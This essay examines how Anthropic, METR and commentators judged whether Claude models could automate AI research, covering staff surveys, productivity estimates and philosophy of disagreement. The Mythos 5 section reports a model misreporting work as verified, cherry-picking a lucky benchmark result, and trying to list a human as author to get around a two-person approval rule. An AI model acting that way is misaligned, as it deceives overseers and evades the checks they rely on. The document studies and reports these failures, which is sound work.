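Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to determine whether a model could do a researcher's whole job. It gave each model a set of short research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can, because a researcher also has to manage weeks of work, notice when a project is going wrong and cooperate with colleagues.

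Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the pass marks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports a score of 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. In another task, the model made code run 252 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up. The company expected models to soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can. It also thought that building tests to represent all its research might cost more, and work less well, than measuring how AI affected its staff.

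Anthropic began asking its staff for their impressions of the model. This was reasonable because the tests could no longer distinguish a model that could replace a junior researcher from one that couldn't. Employees who used the model every day for their own messy work were more likely to notice the difference.

### The first survey

Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff for the Opus 4.5 survey, mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher. The company would rule out that ability if fewer than half said yes and the median productivity gain was less than threefold, though it would also consider their written comments on the model's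 strengths and weaknesses.

None of the 18 staff thought Opus 4.5 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which was the level set in the policy. Two called it a near-complete replacement for such a researcher, with significant caveats. The median productivity gain was 100% (twice as productive), and the mean was 220% (3.2 times as productive).

The result passed comfortably under Anthropic's rule, but the rule was lenient. Eight of the 18 respondents could have said the model could do the whole job, and the company could still have ruled that out. If the rule had used the mean gain instead of the median, the same answers would have failed.

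Most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, the software they used it through. Anthropic took this to mean that the software contributed more to their productivity than the model did. If so, an improvement to Claude Code could make the next model look better in a survey even if the model had hardly changed.

### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied more heavily on its staff to assess the next model, Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research as very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the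 software around it.

Eleven people chose "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted only the five who chose something else to clarify what they had meant. It reported that these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct its report.

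It makes sense to check whether people understood a question, but nobody checked with the other 11, so the corrections could only make the model look weaker. If a fifth of each group had misread the question, Anthropic would have found the one mistaken person among the five who rated the model highly and missed the two or so among the other 11.

METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think the pressure had been strong. The AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was harsher. He did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. He agreed with another commentator who had called the process "flimsy".

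These pressures work against the financial incentives that might lead employees to exaggerate how fast AI is improving, because a finding that a model had crossed this threshold would have brought extra duties under the policy. The incentive to avoid those duties was probably fairly weak for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already promised to write the main document the policy would require, a sabotage risk report, for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

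The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor problem.

METR considered the choice of answers a more serious problem. The lowest probability anyone could give was "under 50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen perfectly calibrated people would all have ticked that box whether the true chance was 1% or 45%. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted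 a larger sample, more neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. Its own trial of software developers had made it sceptical that people are calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

The survey also covered only part of the danger. AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers if it ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research.

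METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the employees were probably right about Opus 4.6, but METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

In *The Memo*, lifearchitect (2026) reported a very different impression of the same model, calling it "far, far beyond human" and writing that it felt "both superhuman and complete". That impression came from trying the model on a set of prompts, while Anthropic's staff had to compare it with a colleague who holds down a job. A model could easily do brilliantly on the prompts and badly in the comparison with a colleague.

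### Mythos Preview and a judgment that is hard to explain

In April 2026, Anthropic finished its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. By then the automated research tasks were almost useless for ruling anything out. For example, Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of about 52. A factor of four represents four to eight hours of skilled human work.

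The company's definition of the dangerous level had also changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model now reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Being able to replace one entry-level researcher is no longer enough, though the survey still asked about that.

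Of the eighteen people who answered, one thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had questioned people further, as happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time.

Before any follow-up, five of 16 people did not call replacement unlikely for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 put it at 50% or higher for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the newer model as a striking leap, but the share of surveyed staff who saw a possible replacement barely changed. The leap may have done little for the abilities a junior researcher needs, people may have become harder to impress, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. The samples are too small to determine which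 of these explanations apply, and surveys of this size would probably miss a gradual approach to the threshold.

Anthropic gave staff's experience with the model in their daily work, rather than the survey, as the main reason for its conclusion. It wrote that staff had used the model extensively and explored what it could automate, and that it did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, made this judgment after talking to employees and observing how research was going, so it was based partly on other people's impressions. Anthropic called the decision informed but said its basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible to others, because the model did so well on any task defined and checkable enough to serve as a formal test.

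This explanation has some merit. If a company turns every weakness it can define precisely into a test and trains models until they pass, the remaining weaknesses will be those nobody has managed to define. The staff's judgment could therefore be sound even if it conflicted with every available score. But a mistaken company could give the same explanation, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether the staff are right.

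The basis for staff impressions also need not stay private. In the survey, employees named several of the model's weaknesses, including managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, and checking its own work. A patient interviewer, like those who questioned the neonatal nurses, might learn much more from them than this list contains. Staff could also count how often each weakness stopped the model from finishing a job.

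The absence of a replacement is stronger evidence the harder people looked for one. Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the card. Six weeks is ample time to find out that a model makes bad mistakes, but less adequate for finding out what it could do once people had reorganised their work around it, which was closer to the subject of the survey's three-month question.

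To convey the intuition, Anthropic described three failures. In the first, an engineer asked the model for a tutorial on adapting software optimisations to a different kind of chip, and caught four factual errors in it. When the engineer asked for a "triple-check", the model found four more, including a function it had made up. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

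In the second, the user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface would accept two consecutive messages from a user. The model answered yes, then switched to no, quoting outdated documentation from memory. It could have settled the question at the start by sending a test request, but it sent one only when the user told it to, and the request worked.

The third failure looks less like carelessness. After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It noted that the typical time was about 7.58 microseconds but still recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best.

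Any of these mistakes would embarrass a good researcher, but good researchers make embarrassing mistakes too. Anthropic picked the cases from internal reports of problems, partly because they were easy to share, and did not say how many successful sessions there had been for each failure. The cases show that the staff's complaints had some basis, but not how much weight to give them. More informatively, Anthropic wrote that these faults recurred in its models and that several full-time employees had been trying to fix them for months. Faults this persistent suggest a real obstacle, as does the failure to learn on the job that Patel described.

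The best support in the card came from external testers, who gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. It missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time, and partly because it misjudged the quality of its ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had complained of much the same problems.

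### Whether AI had sped up the research

Anthropic also had to decide whether AI was already accelerating its progress. On its own index, which combines many benchmark results, its models appeared to have recently begun improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

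In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic looked into these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan and appeared to have made a discovery. This is useful evidence that the people closest to a model can overrate it at first. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on claims in the model's favour, and nobody looked for employees who might have underrated the model's part in their work.

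### What a fourfold gain would mean

In the same card, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without any AI. The figure is a geometric mean of widely varying answers. The company said it took the estimate seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. But it argued that research does not speed up by the same factor as individual productivity, because ideas also have to be tested with scarce computing power. It estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than a doubling, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large.

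Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he offered one simple reading, that Anthropic would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He calls this a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". His rough guess for the true figure was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put it nearer 1.5 than 4.

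The number could also mean that employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks. That would be a weaker claim, because it is about speed rather than value.

Greenblatt also worked out what a genuine fourfold acceleration would do to AI progress. He assumes that research depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments:

progress in AI research = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

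If both double, research goes twice as fast. If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, the second factor is 1 and research speeds up by

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster employees would not affect. So the overall pace becomes

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

That is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic. The same calculation with Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.18 times as fast. The result also depends a good deal on the exponent, which he admits is uncertain. He considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold acceleration of labour makes overall progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, and at the upper end Anthropic would already have passed its threshold.

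Greenblatt and Anthropic also disagree about how much faster labour must be for overall progress to double, a question no staff survey could settle. Greenblatt's formula puts the figure at about 5.3 times, while Anthropic's estimate implies something like 40. At 30 times, roughly the limit of the range in which he trusts the formula, progress would be more than four times as fast. He thought that Anthropic should publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it. Alternatively, if the company privately regards the fourfold figure as little more than a measure of enthusiasm, it should tell readers so.

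If Greenblatt came to believe that labour really had sped up fourfold, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would fall from five years to about 2.5. Most of that change would come from concluding that present models were closer to these milestones than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress afterwards. A forecaster like him uses a productivity survey to measure how capable the models are, so a vague question can shift the forecast by years.

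Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to keep asking its staff. He thinks careful surveys are among the best sources available on models that the public cannot use. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of productivity and are interested in forecasting than from a representative sample. Such employees would misunderstand the question less often, but they may share theories about where AI is heading, and their answers could reflect those theories as much as their experience.

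Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This estimate excludes projects that people take on only because AI makes them quick, but it doesn't measure how much the extra output was worth. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" but found the overall claim plausible. By the autumn, employees gave METR an average estimate of about 12 times for their best internal model.

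### The cards after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were weaker than Mythos Preview, so the company could rely on its earlier conclusion about that model. The April judgment therefore supported the assessments of all three models.

Mythos 5, a stronger model, followed in June 2026, and Anthropic had to make a new assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model again gave daily use as the most significant reason to think it could not replace the company's researchers. On acceleration, the company cited its capability index, which showed a jump of about the same size as the previous one, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its work, most of which it kept private for competitive reasons. It reported that AI was helping substantially, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgment, but was well short of doubling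 the pace of progress.

This time the company described the failures more systematically. It had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of the model for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, then sort the problems into groups. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In nine it had worked around a block instead of stopping.

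In one of those nine, a rule required two people to approve any code an agent had written. The model tried to record a human as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. In another session, an engineer asked the model to monitor a software release. It reported no sign of errors because it was searching for only one type, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names.

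These counts are an improvement on three hand-picked stories. Outsiders can see that the most common group made up a little under 5% of the sample. Anthropic also described several sessions of roughly median value, most of them largely successful, so readers no longer saw only the failures. But the card gives no comparable count for human employees, and a low error rate can matter a great deal if the errors are serious and hard to notice.

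METR also tested Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR drew on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. With Opus 4.6, METR had enough evidence of its own to set the staff survey aside. By June, its tests were running into the same problem that had led Anthropic to consult its staff.

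### Letting models do the rating

Anthropic has also begun using its models to judge work that employees would once have judged. In *When AI builds itself*, a Claude model decided whether Claude Code sessions had succeeded. By its ratings, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what to do next. A separate Claude model that could see how each session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The company's R&D Automation Index, which measures how far AI has taken over its research and development, also relies on ratings by its own models.

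Ratings of this kind avoid some of the faults of staff surveys. A model can go through thousands of sessions, more than any employee has time to read, and its ratings don't rely on employees' memories, which a good week can skew. If Anthropic keeps the same model and instructions, it can also apply the same standard to successive releases.

But a model that rates similar models may share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect. The most common fault in the Mythos 5 sample was stating guesses as fact. In one session the model told a user that it had "verified end-to-end" a reporting tool it had never run, and the tool failed as soon as the user tried it. A rater could spot that failure because the user's complaint was in the record. If the user had not tried the tool until the next day, the session would have ended with a confident claim of success, and a rater inclined to accept such claims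 would have counted the session as a success. Having people rate a sample of the same sessions would show how often model raters make that mistake.

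## Why impressions fail to persuade people who lack them

An engineer who can't fully explain what she has learned from frontier models can still share part of it with a colleague. She can send him a transcript of an agent's best work, summarize her month with the model, or tell him how astonished she was. He can take all of this seriously and still reasonably keep his forecast, because she might well have shared the same things if she were wrong.

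### What gets lost between user and listener

A single transcript usually looks hand-picked. Suppose the engineer has run 500 sessions and sends her colleague the best one. If the model manages the feat it shows in half of all sessions, she was practically certain to have an example. If the model manages it in only one session out of a hundred, her chance of having at least one example is still 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Because an example is almost equally likely at either rate, her colleague learns that the feat is possible but hardly anything about how often it happens. A sceptic's screenshot of an absurd mistake has the same weakness. If the colleague picks a comparable task himself and she runs it once in front of him, a success is 50 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

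A summary can cover more of an engineer's sessions with a model, but it tends to leave out what convinced her. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model set up programming tools in an environment that didn't support them. It downloaded a program built for a different distribution of the operating system and patched it until it ran. An engineer may recognise this as the kind of improvisation she would expect from an experienced colleague. The summary "it got the tools working" omits the improvisation and could equally describe an installation script.

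Surprise is also hard to convey. Suppose two people are weighing whether AI is advancing fast or slowly, and they agree that a certain result had a 90% chance of occurring if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. After seeing the result, the one who began with even odds becomes 90% confident that AI is advancing fast, while the one who was already 90% confident moves to about 99%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same output, but only the first is likely to write an excited post about it. A reader who doesn't know what the writer expected can't tell from the excitement how much the model accomplished.

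### A post announcing that AGI had arrived

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 LessWrong post by a writer whom commenters call Gordon, has several of these problems. Gordon had been coding with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 since their release just over two weeks earlier. He listed four abilities that he thought he would have expected of AGI in 2018: novel reasoning, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to attempt most tasks that people can do. He thought it hard to deny that the new models had the first three, and blamed most of their trouble with the fourth on the software around them. He called them "minimum viable AGI", but conceded that they lacked much of what people usually mean by AGI, such as continual learning. His main evidence was that he could delegate more coding to them than he would to a junior engineer.

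One reader complained that the post gave no examples of the models meeting these criteria, which the reader said made it one of many posts by people who had used the latest models a great deal and were "blown away/scared". Gordon replied that he assumed his readers used the models too and could judge for themselves. But this reader didn't use agents, and neither did the friend who had passed on the post with some alarm. Gordon had written for people who already had the experience and so needed his report least.

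Gordon also said that most people seemed to agree with him. Another commenter called this selection bias. This commenter completely disagreed but had at first said nothing because they didn't want to debate it, and thought many others had probably done the same. Gordon answered that in his experience votes on the site closely track agreement, though he admitted he had no formal study to support this.

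He then suggested that people read the post as a report that he was "feeling the AGI hard", from someone who had followed the subject for 25 years. With this more modest claim, he conceded most of the first reader's complaint. The claim is also easier to use, because readers now know that he is offering testimony and not an argument.

Much of the disagreement had nothing to do with private evidence. One commenter held that AGI must be able to do anything a typical person can do on a computer, so a single exception would refute the title. That commenter could have watched all of Gordon's sessions, believed everything he said about them, and still rejected the title. Another thought Gordon's view reflected his use of the models for coding, the work developers had most designed them for, and said their competence "falls off pretty steeply in other areas".

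A third commenter, who shared some of his alarm, worried that announcing AGI now would leave people underwhelmed and make them ignore later warnings. This commenter preferred describing what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. Readers could check most of that themselves without first agreeing on a definition of AGI.

### Describing a model that readers could not use

People usually get an overall sense of a new model by talking to it and sharing notable outputs. The public couldn't do this with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had decided not to release it generally. Anthropic instead added an experimental chapter called "Impressions" to the system card, based on what staff in various roles had noticed. The company told readers to treat the chapter as illustrative, not as evidence for or against its formal tests, and warned that even confident claims in the chapter might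 not hold in another setting.

Part of the chapter reports what staff and testers said. Early testers said they could, for the first time, leave a model alone with many hours of work. Several engineers found that their own ability to check the work had become the bottleneck. Testers with long experience of earlier Claude models said those models would acknowledge a mistake and immediately repeat it, and that this was the first one they had seen follow through. That remark will mean a great deal to people who have struggled with those repeated mistakes, but very little to anyone else.

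Readers can check more of an impression if it compares the model with a public one. According to the chapter, Opus 4.6 tends to answer an emotional message with numbered advice under bold headings, while Mythos Preview asks what kind of support the person wants. Readers could check the claim about Opus 4.6 by sending it such a message.

Elsewhere the company reported counts from an experiment in which it connected each of several models to another copy of itself for 200 conversations. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Mythos Preview used 37. Outsiders could try the same experiment on the models they have. However, these figures describe a model's character, which is weak evidence about how near AGI is. The ability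 to work unattended for many hours is much more relevant, but the chapter offers testers' remarks about it without a success rate.

Other parts are openly hand-picked, including puns, short stories and favourite remarks from the company's Slack channels. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed one quotation that had been presented as the new model's because it had come from the older Opus 4.6. The error shows how little readers can learn about the difference between models from a hand-picked excerpt, though it may have been clerical and doesn't show that staff couldn't tell the two models apart.

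### "You have not used the latest model properly"

People who fail to persuade a sceptic often say that the sceptic has used the wrong model or used it badly. In the comments on *AGI is Here*, a user who was trying to extract sections from books and reformat them wrote that models still couldn't follow clearly written, numbered instructions and reported success whatever the result. When others asked about the setup, the user answered "3.1 in aistudio". One of them took this to mean Google's Gemini 3.1, not one of the models Gordon had praised. That commenter said models usually go wrong on this task when they try to read a 200-page PDF whole, and advised telling the model to convert it to text. Gordon said that he gives a model several hundred lines of standing instructions as well as a prompt of a few hundred words.

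The model version makes a difference, as METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 showed. The way people work with a model probably matters too. Anthropic reports that the benefits of Mythos Preview were less clear when people used it interactively, and that some found it too slow. It did better when they left it to work alone for a long time. Someone who had only tried it interactively would have missed much of what impressed the testers.

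The evidence about technique is weaker than the evidence about versions. It comes from a company's account of its own product and a few forum comments, and in its first trial METR saw no clear gain from early practice with Cursor. A sceptic who used last year's model should therefore take the reply more seriously than one who used the current model with a short prompt.

The reply protects the claim from counterevidence when the person giving it won't name any setup whose failure would count against the claim, because there will always be a newer model or a longer prompt to try. Gordon also wondered whether the user's tasks were "too far outside looking like software engineering". He may have been right, but if a model does well only on tasks that resemble software engineering, it is less general than his title implies. The advice about PDFs is a better reply, because the user can follow it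 in a few minutes and see whether the model still fails.

Sceptics can protect their claims in a similar way. The user with the books retorted that Gordon was mistaking a model steered by a patient person for AGI. That is a good objection to a success that took 20 corrections, and Gordon admitted that he often had to bridge gaps for the models. But a sceptic who gives the human all the credit, however little the human did, also makes their view untestable. The two sides could avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand on the model, the setup and how many times the user may step in.

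### Asking what each person predicts

A listener can also test whether an experienced user knows something by asking what she predicts that he doesn't. If she has tacit knowledge, it should show in her forecasts even if she can't explain them, as the neonatal nurses' knowledge showed in theirs.

Suppose her colleague picks ten jobs from his own backlog, and they agree to give a particular agent one attempt at each. She gives it an 80% chance of finishing at least seven, and he gives it 20%. If it does, the odds that her picture of the model is right and his is wrong rise by a factor of four, and if it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. He should pick the jobs because she may have learned to choose work that suits the model.

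A few commenters on *AGI is Here* made forecasts of roughly this kind. One would bet against Opus 4.6 being good enough outside coding and mathematics. Another thought the models were one major improvement away from meeting most people's standards for AGI, and expected that improvement within two years. Gordon was confident that current models could make a peanut butter sandwich, given a few weeks and "some advances in robotics". The first two forecasts need clearer terms before anyone could score them. The third can't be scored because it doesn't specify how large the advances in robotics may be.

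The engineer and her colleague may instead give the same probabilities for every release and test over the next year. In that case, she has learned nothing from her experience about that year that he doesn't already believe. She may still have learned a lot from it, since he might have learned the same things from published results. If they still disagree about 2035, more anecdotes about the current model are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

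### Philosophers on standing firm

Some disagreements will persist because no test will settle them for years. Philosophers have long disputed whether someone may keep a belief when an equally capable person rejects it and neither can convey all their grounds. Their examples come mostly from philosophy, morality and religion.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, describes his disagreements with David Lewis, whose ability he thought formidable. One was about free will, which van Inwagen believes is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

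1. By every external standard, Lewis is at least as well qualified to judge the question, and he understands all of van Inwagen's arguments.
2. Lewis still rejects the conclusion.
3. The arguments they share therefore can't be the whole of what justifies van Inwagen's belief.
4. He is nonetheless justified, since otherwise nobody could be justified in holding a disputed philosophical view.
5. So he probably has some insight that Lewis lacks and that he cannot communicate.

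Van Inwagen calls the last step his best guess and is sure only that the puzzle has some good answer. He thinks the same puzzle arises in politics, where intelligent and well-informed people disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime, yet few give up their political beliefs as a result.

*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls van Inwagen's stance a clear case of bias and says he should be much less certain. A commenter replied that Lewis was in the same position, so the title could just as well have warned against disagreeing with van Inwagen. Another post on that blog, *Reasonable Disagreement*, defends van Inwagen by arguing that what philosophers can communicate doesn't adequately explain their disagreements, so some of their beliefs must be incommunicable. That may be true, but it doesn't show whose incommunicable beliefs are correct,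 because either man's could equally well be wrong.

The argument is weaker still for AGI timelines. Its fourth step relies on it being unattractive to have no philosophical views at all, but a forecaster doesn't face that choice. An engineer who learns that an equally experienced colleague disagrees can lower a probability from 70% to 55% and still have a view. The first step also rarely holds for AI. Lewis had heard everything van Inwagen could say, while most people arguing about AI have only exchanged a few anecdotes. They should try careful questioning and forecasts before they conclude that an insight can't be communicated.

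Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, argues that my own intuitions affect my reasoning differently from other people's. When something seems wrong to me, that intuition can guide my reasoning directly, but your intuition can affect it only through my belief that you have it and my view of how far to trust you. I can therefore rationally place a basic trust in my own intuitions that I don't owe to yours. Learning that you disagree may lower my confidence, but it need not make me give up my belief.

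*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* rejects the step from guidance to trust. We trust our own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable. If we are entitled to do that, we must extend the same trust to other people's intuitions and suspend judgment when theirs conflict with ours. The argument's success depends on whether the entitlement comes from having an intuition at all or from the intuition being one's own.

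Users of AI can partly avoid this dispute, because they have evidence about how reliable their impressions are. The developers in METR's first trial had direct access to their own sense of how fast they were working, but it was wrong. Wedgwood is right that the engineer can't reason from her colleague's experience as she does from her own. But reading about such a trial gives her a reason, independent of anybody's intuitions, to doubt her own impression.

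Ernest Sosa argues in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2010) that people build up many of their convictions over years, from experiences they have largely forgotten and inferences they never put into words. They therefore can't give an opponent all their reasons, even in a long and honest discussion. Arguments that equals must give way to each other typically assume that both have the same evidence, but in these disagreements they don't, so someone whose undisclosed reasons are in fact good may be entitled to keep the belief.

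This fits a heavy user better than van Inwagen's argument does, because it requires no special insight. She has seen thousands of results that nobody else saw, but her opponent may have seen thousands of others.

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), Richard Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window at a college quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other seems to see nobody. Each has an experience that the other lacks, and before they talk, each can reasonably believe what they seem to see. Once they talk, each knows that the other has private evidence too, and Feldman counts that knowledge as further evidence. He concludes that if neither has a reason to think their own experience is more trustworthy, both should suspend judgment.

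Sosa's reasoning still has some force against this. If people can't disclose all their reasons, they also can't establish that the reasons on each side are equally good, and one side's may be much better. But that helps only the person with the better reasons, and neither can tell who that is from how sure they feel, because skilled and unskilled intuitions can feel equally certain. Feldman's advice is therefore safer for people who have no track record to consult.

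### Two heavy users with opposite impressions

Suppose two engineers have each spent a year directing AI agents. One thinks the models can already do almost anything and expects AGI by 2029, while the other thinks they fail as soon as a job becomes unfamiliar and expects it after 2040. Each could claim an incommunicable insight, so van Inwagen's argument favours neither. Wedgwood's argument would let both lean towards their own view, but with less confidence. On Sosa's account, the engineer with the better reasons may remain confident, though neither knows which of them that is. Feldman would have both give up their confidence, and he has the strongest case, because each knows that the other also has a year's worth of evidence.

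However, the engineers shouldn't simply split the difference, because both may be right about what they saw, whereas only one of the people at Feldman's window can be right about the dean. One engineer may have built new web applications while the other maintained 20-year-old control software. If they trust each other's reports, they should conclude that the models are very good at the first job and poor at the second. That counts against the first engineer's belief that the models are nearly general, but it doesn't establish the second engineer's date, because it doesn't show how quickly the models will improve at the work they now do badly.

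### A user and a non-user

Feldman's reply mostly fails if the engineer's colleague has never used an agent. The engineer has private evidence about the model, her colleague has none, and both know this. He should move a long way towards her view on whether the current model can fix a certain kind of bug, and she has little reason to move towards his view.

He may still know things relevant to AGI timelines that she doesn't, such as how fast companies can build power stations or how long earlier technologies took to spread, but he can usually just tell her. After a long enough conversation, she would have his evidence as well as her own, while he would have only her report of her impressions.

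Someone with more evidence isn't always the better judge. A man who has been drinking knows better than his sober friend how alert he feels, but the friend is right to take his car keys, because drinkers often feel alert whether or not they are fit to drive. A non-user could make the same argument about enthusiasm for AI, but he would need evidence that using the models misleads people about the specific claim being made. If an engineer says that AI makes her twice as fast, he has some evidence, because users in trials have misjudged their speed. He has much less if she says that the agent fixed a bug, the tests passed and the repair has held for a month.

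## How much weight outsiders should give to testimony from hands-on experience

When an engineer tells someone what she concluded from her sessions with a model, he learns something even if he never sees the sessions. Richard Feldman, who imagined the two people at the window, summarized the principle as "evidence of evidence is evidence". Anything that suggests there is evidence for a claim also supports the claim. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, illustrate this with a news item about researchers who found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent cell phone use. Readers should become more confident of the link even though they don't know what that evidence is.

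### When a report of evidence supports a claim

Fitelson (2011) shows in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* that the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" has exceptions. Suppose someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. A bystander learns only that the card is black. This raises the probability that John knows the card is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and anyone who knows that has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the bystander has no more reason than before to think the card is an ace. That probability is still 1 in 13, because learning that the card is black rules out the two red aces along with the other red cards.

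Tal and Comesaña reply that this refutes only versions of the principle that concern a particular piece of evidence, because the bystander has learned nothing about whether John saw an ace of any suit. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, answers this by changing the story so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the probability that John has any evidence for an ace, but the probability of an ace still doesn't change.

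Roche also shows when the principle does hold. Let E be what the listener learns, S the statement that the speaker has good evidence, and H the claim at issue. If E makes S more probable and S makes H more probable, then E supports H as long as

P(H | S and E) ≥ P(H | S)

P(H | not S and E) ≥ P(H | not S)

In words, once the listener knows whether the speaker has good evidence, the report itself must not count against the claim. The card example breaks the second condition. If the card is not the ace of spades, the chance that it is an ace is 3 in 51, or 5.9%. Learning that the card is black lowers that chance to 1 in 25, or 4%.

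Ordinary testimony usually meets both conditions. In Roche's example, the head of a department has emailed that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague believes it is at 3:30 today. You should take his belief seriously even though you don't know his reasons, because he may have heard that the time had changed. Likewise, you should take an engineer's view of AGI seriously if she tends to believe only what her evidence supports.

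The principle could have exceptions. If a company showed its staff secret demonstrations mainly when its public products had stalled, news of a demonstration would make it more likely both that employees had seen something impressive and that progress had slowed. Philosophers also haven't agreed on an exact statement of the principle. Tal and Comesaña proposed a repaired version, but McCutcheon offers a counterexample to it in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*.

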